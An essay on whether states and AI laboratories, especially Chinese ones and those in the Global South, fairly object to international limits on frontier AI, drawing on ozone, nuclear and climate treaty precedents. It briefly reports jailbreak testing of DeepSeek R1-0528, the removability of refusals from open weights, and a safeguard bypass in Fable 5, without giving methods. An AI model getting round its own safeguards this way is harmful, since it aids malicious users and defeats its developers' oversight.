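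CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek's models in 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap is better evidence of how much effort DeepSeek made than of what determined attackers can do, because anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did little better. In an independent assessment from April 2026 cited by Anthropic, it refused requests about weapons of mass destruction far less often than the leading American models.

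Hajdari writes that China's government requires models to pass official safety and content reviews before release, while the White House's review of new models is voluntary. The Chinese reviews don't cover changes a developer makes afterwards, and they focus heavily on politics. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that endangers state power. Passing such a review is little evidence of whether a model would help someone make a virus. But the requirement shows that Chinese companies can operate under compulsory tests before release, which makes it harder for them or their American competitors to call such tests unworkable.

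The companies have also made voluntary promises. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most Chinese companies did not sign the safety commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only one that did. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments at home, promising to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Chinese companies may simply have preferred a Chinese forum. Another Carnegie Endowment study (2025) traces China's AI safety association, founded in February 2025, to concerns that a small group of Chinese scientists had held since the late 2010s.

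The best comparison across countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to early June 2026. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, then graded nine companies on an American school scale.

| Company | Country | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms |
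|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- |
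| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

All three Chinese companies score well below the leaders, but two of them score above xAI and Mistral. The three companies at the frontier have the three best scores, and the failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company, so position in the race explains the results better than nationality does. The frontier companies can afford larger safety teams, and their models are dangerous enough to need them.

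Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which include user privacy, watermarking and performance on safety benchmarks. Both failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers thought their overall grades were due more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts, and called it "complete passivity" to leave the gravest risks to the government. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, but Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which xAI and Mistral did not.

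The same index weakens the leaders' claim that they accept limits others avoid. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not stop. Chinese laboratories can't free-ride on promises the leaders have withdrawn, but they can fairly be blamed for not running inexpensive tests that their government doesn't forbid and whose results their American rivals publish.

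### China's own export controls

A sincere objector treats others by the same rule it wants them to follow. China began to face that test on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying listed models overseas. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

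A week later, the ministry that drafted these rules accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security. After October, China can no longer plausibly object to AI export controls as such, because it has accepted that a government may keep some AI technology within its borders and that the danger of misuse can be a reason to do so.

The Chinese government can still object to how far the American controls go, since its own draft is narrower. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it doesn't cover foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A laboratory in Indonesia could keep using a restricted Chinese model online, while Anthropic refuses to serve companies in China. American chip controls also limit what China can build for itself, whereas the draft mostly restricts the technology others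 can take from China.

The exemptions may matter less over time. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If companies stop publishing their best models, the exemption for open-source technology will cover only weaker ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

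Outside AI, China has also used export controls much like the American ones. In October 2025 it announced rules on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. The rules would have covered products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, but China suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce. This suggests that Beijing objects more to being subject to such controls than to the controls themselves. That counts against its sincerity, but whether a particular American control is fair to Chinese laboratories is still an open question.

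### The talks of 2026

Talks between the US and Chinese governments provide some evidence of what limits China would accept. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online. Before they met again in September, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged them to define urgent safety concerns and share research on AI. After that summit, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

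Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

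These limits closely resemble those Cai proposed. They apply equally to both countries, and keeping them puts neither at a disadvantage. China had already accepted one of them in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. So China does not reject every shared limit. But nothing agreed in 2026 would slow the development or stop the release of any model, and a government can endorse human control in general without giving anything up.

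The talks don't settle whether China would refuse a fair pause, because neither government publicly proposed one to the other. Hajdari wrote in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. Bessent's prediction that China won't pause may well be right, but the United States has never tested it with an offer that would let Chinese laboratories reach the same ceiling as American ones. China hasn't said what it would accept either, though it could do so without waiting for Washington, for example by publishing the conditions under which it would let foreign inspectors check a limit on training.

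Exchanging test results would be an easier place to start. It wouldn't require the United States to relax its chip controls, and Chinese officials and scholars have already asked for common ways of assessing risk. If American laboratories were sharing their results on biological weapons, for instance, it would be hard to blame unfair terms for a Chinese refusal to do the same.

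## States without frontier AI

Most governments have no frontier laboratory, so a pause on frontier training would not require them to stop anything. They are instead asked to apply rules that others wrote, rely on models that others can switch off, or wait for abilities that richer countries already have. A state that refuses is free-riding only if it withholds something the scheme needs from it.

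### What a refusal would consist of

In the example of the five laboratories, each laboratory's restraint is worth 4 units to everyone. A state without a laboratory would receive all 20 units and give up nothing, as a perfect free-rider would, but only because it has no training to give up.

A state without frontier AI may also be able to contribute by refusing to host forbidden training. Suppose it could earn 6 units by letting a foreign company do such training in its data centres, and that this would cancel the benefit of one laboratory's restraint. The state would then have 22 units (16 plus 6), against 20 if it turned the company away, and everyone else would lose 4. With no agreement, it would have only the 6. The state is therefore much better off with an agreement that requires it to turn the company away than with no agreement, and if the agreement is fair, hosting the training is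 free-riding. Shipping has long had this problem, because owners can register their vessels in countries with light rules. Chinese companies' reported use of data centres in Southeast Asia shows that computing can move in the same way, although that use is legal and gets round American export controls, not a shared pause.

Adopting an untested open model is usually a different kind of fault. A ministry that installs one in its hospitals is careless, but it mostly endangers its own citizens and takes nothing from other countries. The danger spreads to other countries if the model starts attacking outside systems. Many governments also lack anyone who could run the tests that the British and American centres ran on Kimi K3, so they can hardly be blamed for skipping them if those centres keep their results private.

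A government might also sign a treaty and never enforce it. If it has no inspectors, the other parties can train some. If it has inspectors but tells them to stay away from a valuable data centre, it is acting much like a state that hosts forbidden training. A country with no large data centres can refuse to sign without making anyone less safe, and on Arneson's view that isn't unfair, but it loses this excuse once somebody builds one there.

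### What governments and scholars have said

Leaders in the Global South have talked mostly about access to AI and a say in its rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge". Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance "is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South." In its continental strategy of July 2024, the African Union asks its members to build their own skills, data and computing while reducing AI's risks. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary AI guide that year.

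India has come closest to rejecting restraint in principle. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as a principle, meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. But the guidelines also list safety as a principle, and that condition isn't met when a model could cause a catastrophe. Singapore puts more weight on safety research. It hosted the scientists who drew up a shared list of research priorities in 2025, and it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, as does Kenya.

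These governments generally do not deny the danger either. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Singapore all signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

Scholars disagree about the remedy. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI built in the West is poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, wants countries to have what he calls AI sovereignty, the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Marie-Therese Png warned in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) of a "paradox of participation", in which people from the Global South join the discussion but the harms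 continue. Cheap access to American models might satisfy Modi's demand, but it would do little to build the capacity Belli wants, and on Birhane's account it could make Africa more dependent.

### A seat at which table?

Participation figures support the complaint about exclusion. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. Even if a rule produced by such a process shared the burdens well, the states left out could still object that the procedure was unfair.

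The UN includes these states but gives them little power. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing to use and develop AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States, and it passed without a vote. It called for help for developing countries and a non-discriminatory business environment, but did not require anyone to pay.

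In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, but the dialogue can't impose rules on them. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Practical help has progressed a little faster. Zong (2026) reports in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* that AI centres from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean launched a UN-supported network in Geneva on 5 July 2026.

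In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the international AI summits to be held in a developing country. Britain had called its 2023 event a safety summit, but the Indian organisers gave much of their programme to spreading AI's benefits and widening access to computing, with safety as one theme among several. The final declaration was voluntary, and both the United States and China endorsed it. None of these summits has produced a limit on training that a poorer state could be accused of refusing.

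### The June order as seen from abroad

States without frontier AI do not decide who may use the most capable models. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave about 40 organisations access but withheld the model from the public because it could find software flaws. According to Fudan University, the company expanded the group on 2 June to about 150 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, across more than 15 countries. This was a cautious way to release a dangerous tool, and everyone who uses the repaired software benefits. But most governments had no access and had to trust the chosen organisations to find the flaws that mattered to those governments.

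Anthropic released two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government, in a letter from the Commerce Department, ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (company statement quoted in Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government cited national security without giving details, and that Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

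The order cut people abroad off from Fable 5 because of their nationality. In Washington, this could look like a sensible precaution, since the government should be able to stop a model's use quickly if somebody finds a way to make it help with hacking. But a flaw in the model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a Kenyan one, and a Kenyan bank using the model to check its software was no more dangerous than an American bank doing the same. Nobody had to give the Kenyan bank notice, a reason or a way to appeal.

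The government lifted the ban before the end of June, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Mythos 5 came back first, on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 was still unavailable then.

That story also reports that Asian technology executives used the episode to promote their own products. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said it proved that the United States holds a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and is willing to use it. These reactions came from wealthy places with AI companies of their own. A poorer country has fewer alternatives and less influence in Washington, so a similar order could do it more harm and draw less attention.

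A short suspension justifies asking how the next one will work, but not refusing every safety rule that comes from Washington. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argued that the US government can't promise allies it will never cut them off, but can set clear rules for when it may. Such rules could require the government to state its reasons, restrict only the dangerous ability where possible, and set a date for review. They would reduce safety very little, and without them a foreign government has good grounds to keep a second supplier.

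### The cable against "AI sovereignty"

On 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with arguments for answering such worries. The cable, which Reuters saw, said that a 30-day test before release "is not a 'Kill Switch'" and that the government has no "magic button". It did not mention the June order. The first claim is right, because a test before release delays a model for everyone and takes nothing away from people who already depend on it. The second is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to shut down two models worldwide.

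The cable also told diplomats to counter arguments for "AI sovereignty" by promoting American products as the best available and calling attempts to build rival systems from scratch a waste of time and resources. Building a frontier model would be a waste for most countries, given the cost. But Belli's version of sovereignty doesn't require one. A country can keep an adapted open model as a fallback in case a foreign service stops.

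According to The Jerusalem Post, the cable told diplomats to resist "digital sovereignty" measures, including requirements that American companies follow local rules on content moderation. The US government was thus asking other countries to accept American security rules while discouraging them from setting their own. Governments that want poorer states to enforce a shared limit on AI will need those states to have competent regulators, and this part of the cable makes that harder.

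### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day of the cable, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards.

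| Region | Founding signatories, 16 July 2026 | Joined soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
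| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members as of 9 November (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Three days earlier, China had become the first member to ratify the agreement.

WAICO offers its members help and sets no limits on training or releasing AI models. Its priorities include training officials and engineers, joint research, and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, Hajdari reported. If the places went only to WAICO's 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year.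 That could help a small ministry considerably, but it won't give any country a frontier laboratory. Xi also promised cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the launch that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO says that any state may join, and its members include large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

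It is less clear whether joining the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai gives these states any influence over it. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, but in the summer the organisation was still settling its leadership. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that the organisation will help normalise Chinese ideas about state control of information. He points out that institutions do this by training officials and setting technical standards as well as by passing resolutions.

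Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, sees it mainly as a new framework for projects China already ran with individual countries. She thinks it could give Beijing a steady group of supporters at the UN and help Chinese AI companies expand abroad. In her view, the prospect of getting AI capabilities attracts members, and Washington's sudden policy changes have made China look like the more predictable partner.

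WAICO can increase China's influence and still be useful to its members. A government that joins to get training for its engineers isn't endorsing Chinese censorship. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Open models also create less dependence than a hosted service, because Beijing can't switch off a copy that a ministry in Nairobi has already downloaded. The ministry would still depend on China for the next version, which might not be open.

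There would be better evidence that members can overrule the host if the Council adopted a standard that Chinese companies disliked, or published unflattering safety test results for Chinese models. Blablová thinks more rigorous testing under WAICO could also make AI safer worldwide.

India has stayed out of WAICO, as have Nigeria, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, suggested security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons and warned that India could lose influence over international norms. WAICO therefore can't speak for the whole Global South. Membership also doesn't give a country a place in the talks between the United States and China on guardrails.

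### Subsistence and luxury

Climate politics has a well-developed argument about what rich countries may ask of poor ones. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two environmentalists in Delhi, objected to tallies of greenhouse gases that treated methane from a poor farmer's rice field like exhaust from cars in Europe and North America. The American philosopher Henry Shue developed the point in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), arguing that it is unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries. He also criticised plans to make the cheapest cuts first, wherever they are, because cutting a farmer's emissions may cost little money and still take away the farmer's living.

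Hardly any use of AI is as necessary as food, but some come close because they protect life or livelihood where people have no good alternative. Examples include flood warnings, advice on crop disease, and a first reading of chest X-rays in a district without a radiologist. The same X-ray software in a well-staffed private hospital is a convenience. Whether a use resembles subsistence therefore depends more on the user's situation than on the technology. Governments will be tempted to stretch the category, but police camera networks and national models built for prestige don't belong in it.

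Limits on frontier training barely touch these uses, but several other kinds of restraint could.

| Measure | Likely effect on a rural clinic that reads X-rays with AI |
|---|---|
| Cap or pause on frontier training | None on its present software; better tools may come later |
| Tests before release | A short wait for new models, or none if weak models are exempt |
| Limits on open weights | It keeps the copy it has but may not get a successor to adapt |
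| Denial of chips | Local computers to run the software become scarce |
| Ban on distillation | Small, cheap models made from large ones may disappear |
| Cutting off foreign users | A hosted service can stop overnight |

Shue's argument therefore gives a poorer state strong grounds to object to a sudden loss of access or a blanket ban on open models, but little reason to oppose a cap on the largest training runs. Developers don't carry out those runs to meet basic needs, such as keeping a clinic open.

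The argument about easy cuts also applies to governments. Restricting foreigners can be the politically easiest way to reduce a risk, because foreigners don't vote. In June the measure turned out to be politically difficult, because Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans as well. If a company could reliably check its users' nationality, the next government could restrict foreigners alone.

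A long pause might also delay benefits that poor people need most. If AI research would have produced a better malaria drug in 2030 and a two-year pause moves it to 2032, people will die who would have lived. Those who propose a pause should take this harm seriously, but it is a reason to keep the pause short or to exempt medical research that doesn't need a more dangerous general model. The earlier drug would also save those people only if it reached them. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

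### Exposure to disaster

Supporters of restraint can reply that poorer countries have at least as much to lose from an AI disaster. In June 2024 criminals attacked the computers of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, which does the testing for public hospitals. For weeks its laboratories could not send results automatically, and staff had to phone urgent results to doctors during an mpox outbreak. The criminals did not need advanced AI, but open models as good at hacking as Kimi K3 could let far more people attempt such an attack, and a country with few security specialists would take longer to recover.

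Countries with fewer connected systems offer hackers fewer targets, but they would still be vulnerable to an engineered virus and, judging by the vaccine figures, might wait a long time for help. So a government in the Global South can't easily claim that restraint protects only the rich. The more exposed a state is, the more it benefits from restraint. Under the principle of fair play, that makes it harder for the state to justify profiting from other countries' restraint while hosting the training they have forbidden.

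States without frontier AI are exposed to its dangers, but that doesn't make every demand on them fair. They did little to create the danger and have the least money to guard against it, which supports their claim to a vote and to help with the costs. Earlier treaties often answered such claims by giving poorer members lighter duties. But their exposure doesn't justify sheltering dangerous training to attract investment, because neighbouring countries would share the risk and receive none of the money.

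## How latecomers were brought into earlier treaties, and comparable terms for AI

The best way to test whether a party really objects to unfair terms is to offer the terms it wants and see whether it joins. Governments have tried something like this in the treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and climate change. Much of the argument over each was about differentiated obligations, meaning duties that vary with a party's past contribution to a problem, its wealth or its capacity.

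### China, India and the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had to cut first, and a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay its own cuts by ten years.

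China and India stayed out anyway. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, or more than 20 times as much per person. Both governments argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay the extra cost of preventing more. India also feared depending on foreign companies for the replacement chemicals. The two countries had caused little of the existing damage but could have caused much more. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had all obeyed the rules, the ten-year delay would have allowed their growing demand to double CFC production from its 1986 level.

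In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and changed its terms. They created a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), mentioned two newly industrialising nations with over a third of the world's population, evidently meaning China and India. Rich members also promised to pass on substitute technologies under "fair and most favourable conditions". According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new one met many of their concerns and she would recommend it to her government. China's representative promised to recommend it too.

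Both countries followed through. China joined on 14 June 1991, less than a year later (UNEP, *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1991). After China joined, the members agreed to raise the fund to $200 million, the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India joined in June 1992, which brought the total to $240 million. China closed most of its remaining CFC plants in 2007, more than two years before its deadline.

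India and China were both objectors by this test. They named their terms, accepted something close to them and then phased out CFCs, although the fund covered most of China's costs. Trade sanctions may also have influenced them, because the Protocol required members to stop trading in the chemicals with non-members. Pfluger concludes that India joined both to get the payments and technology and to avoid these sanctions. But the 1987 text already contained trade restrictions, and both governments stayed out until they were offered money.

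### India and the nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The other members give up the right to have them. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

India asked in 1965 for a treaty that treated all countries alike, and declined to join the treaty it was offered. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It tested five more on 11 and 13 May 1998.

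In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, argued that the five nuclear powers said nuclear weapons kept them safe while telling everyone else to do without. Dozens of other countries had an American security guarantee, but India had no guarantee from anyone and had two nuclear-armed neighbours. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to run for 25 years, and Singh wrote that when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, they made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent. India wanted either every country to disarm or all countries to have equal security.

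Much of this is right as a criticism of the terms. The treaty set no date for disarmament, and none of the five has given up its weapons, although the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. India also behaved like an objector in some respects. It had signed no treaty that forbade the tests, carried out the 1998 tests openly and then announced that it would hold no more. The 1974 test looks worse, since India took help that Canada had offered for peaceful use and made an explosive with it.

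Critics doubted that fairness was the real motive. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was militarily safer in 1998 than it had been ten years earlier, and that the principled arguments had nothing to do with the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the nuclear tests to a new consensus that India needed the weapons and to a strong public desire for international recognition.

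In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule against selling to states that don't open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India had agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, left the other eight reactors uninspected and still didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

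India has kept the moratorium, so it accepted duties once it got something in return. But nobody has offered the universal disarmament that Singh said India wanted, so his sincerity about that is untested. India also accepted an exemption for itself alone. A state that objected to discrimination in principle would have asked for a rule that other states could meet too. India seems to have sincerely objected to being in the lower class of states, but it is less clear that it objected to there being two classes.

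The exemption also set an awkward precedent, because a country that had refused to join for forty years got much of what members get and still didn't have to join. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and was turned down, which makes it harder to present the exemption as a reward for good conduct under a general rule.

### The Senate's objection and the Paris pledges

In climate negotiations, the loudest complaint of unfairness came from the richest party, the United States. The 1992 UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and listed the developed countries that had to take the lead. In July 1997, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign any agreement requiring developed countries to limit emissions unless developing countries made specific commitments for the same period. It also opposed any agreement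 that would seriously harm the American economy.

The Kyoto Protocol followed that December. It required developed countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–12, but required no cuts from China or India. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Senate had a point about the list, because Kyoto had sorted countries by their position in 1992, and China still had no limit when it became the largest emitter in about 2006. But the average American emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide in 1997 as the average Chinese person. Asking both countries to start limiting emissions in the same period ignored that difference. The Senate could have proposed a later date for China, or a limit that took effect once emissions per person reached a set level.

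The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the two lists of duties. Every country sets its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. China and India both made pledges, and the United States joined in 2016. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The Senate's main complaint was that developing countries had no commitments, but the United States has twice left an agreement in which they do, so unfairness was at most part of the reason. The Senate's defenders can say that Paris did not fully meet its demands, since the pledges are not binding targets. Different presidents also made these decisions, so the record doesn't reveal a single American motive.

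The Paris Agreement is a weaker test of China and India, because each government sets its own share and so has little reason to refuse it. This approach brought in nearly every country, but at the expense of ambition. The UN estimated in 2025 that even if every country kept its pledges, the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C, well above the agreement's goals. Self-chosen limits would suit AI even less, because one developer's loose limit could endanger everyone.

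### Delayed duties

Montreal's grace period has rough counterparts in AI policy. California's and New York's laws spare small companies most duties until they grow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes bringing countries in by stages, starting with the United States, China and any others that can make advanced chips.

A delay set in years suits ozone better than AI. CFCs accumulate slowly, so a tonne released ten years late does roughly the harm it would have done earlier, and the total is predictable. In AI, a single model might do the damage, and such a model gets easier to build every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of about 59,000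 over ten years. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which a well-equipped hobbyist might manage. The trend may not last that long, but after five years the figure would already be about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

A trailing developer's grace period should therefore end when its models become dangerous, regardless of the date, as it would under a common ceiling on capability. Fixed-date delays are better reserved for duties such as detailed reporting, where lateness does little harm.

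### Payments

UNEP's *Decision II/8* limited the ozone fund to paying countries' agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra costs of complying. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, the fund's committee had to choose the most cost-effective option, take account of any savings and check that nobody claimed the same cost twice. An AI fund could follow the same rules. It would pay for outside tests, better security or chips left idle during a pause, but not for the profits a start-up hoped to make by dominating the market.

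The money could come from the leaders' profits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, mention the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. That money would arrive too late for a start-up that has to survive a pause next year. Regular contributions would suit the start-up better, like the payments that kept the fifth laboratory participating in the five-laboratory example.

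Payments can also reward threats. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An AI laboratory could likewise announce a reckless training run so that others would pay it to cancel. Payments may even encourage honest recipients to produce more of the harm they are paid to prevent. Under Kyoto's carbon market, chemical plants in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms when they make a refrigerant. Because the credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, the plants had a reason to make more refrigerant.

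An AI fund could reduce both problems by covering only projects that were under way before negotiations began, and by paying only after inspectors confirmed that the developer had stopped. It couldn't eliminate them, because a developer that expects negotiations next year can start a project now.

Countries that promise funding can also cheat by not paying. Members had pledged $53.3 million to the ozone fund for 1991, but Tolba reported in June that only $12.7 million had arrived. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a complaint in 1992 that a great many countries had failed to pay. Payments later improved, and edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* put the total paid out at about $900 million by the time developing countries' limits began in 1999.

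The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries some protection against non-payment. Its London amendment said that their ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. If these fell short, a country could notify the Protocol's secretariat, and the other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case. AI proposals rarely include a similar protection, although leaders who kept their promises would lose nothing by offering it.

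### Sharing the benefits

Most proposals for bringing in trailing states rely on benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns, and suggests that governments could make any of these conditional on following safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" whose members would get safe, advanced AI in return for joining a governance regime.

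*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes furthest, proposing a single international project to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. The project would distribute the benefits to every country that signed, but most signatories would have no access to its internal research. They would depend on a promise from those inside to share the benefits, much as non-nuclear states depend on the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

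The Canadian reactor shows the main danger, which is that technology offered for peaceful purposes may be just as useful for the purpose the treaty forbids. Computing power is an extreme case because the same chips can diagnose disease or train a dangerous model. The offers differ a good deal in how easily they could be misused.

| Offer | Could it spread a dangerous capability? | Can the giver take it back? |
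|---|---|---|
| Money | Indirectly, if the recipient buys chips | Future payments only |
| Safety research and testing methods | Sometimes, since some methods also improve models | No |
| Use of a hosted model | Only as far as its safeguards fail | At once |
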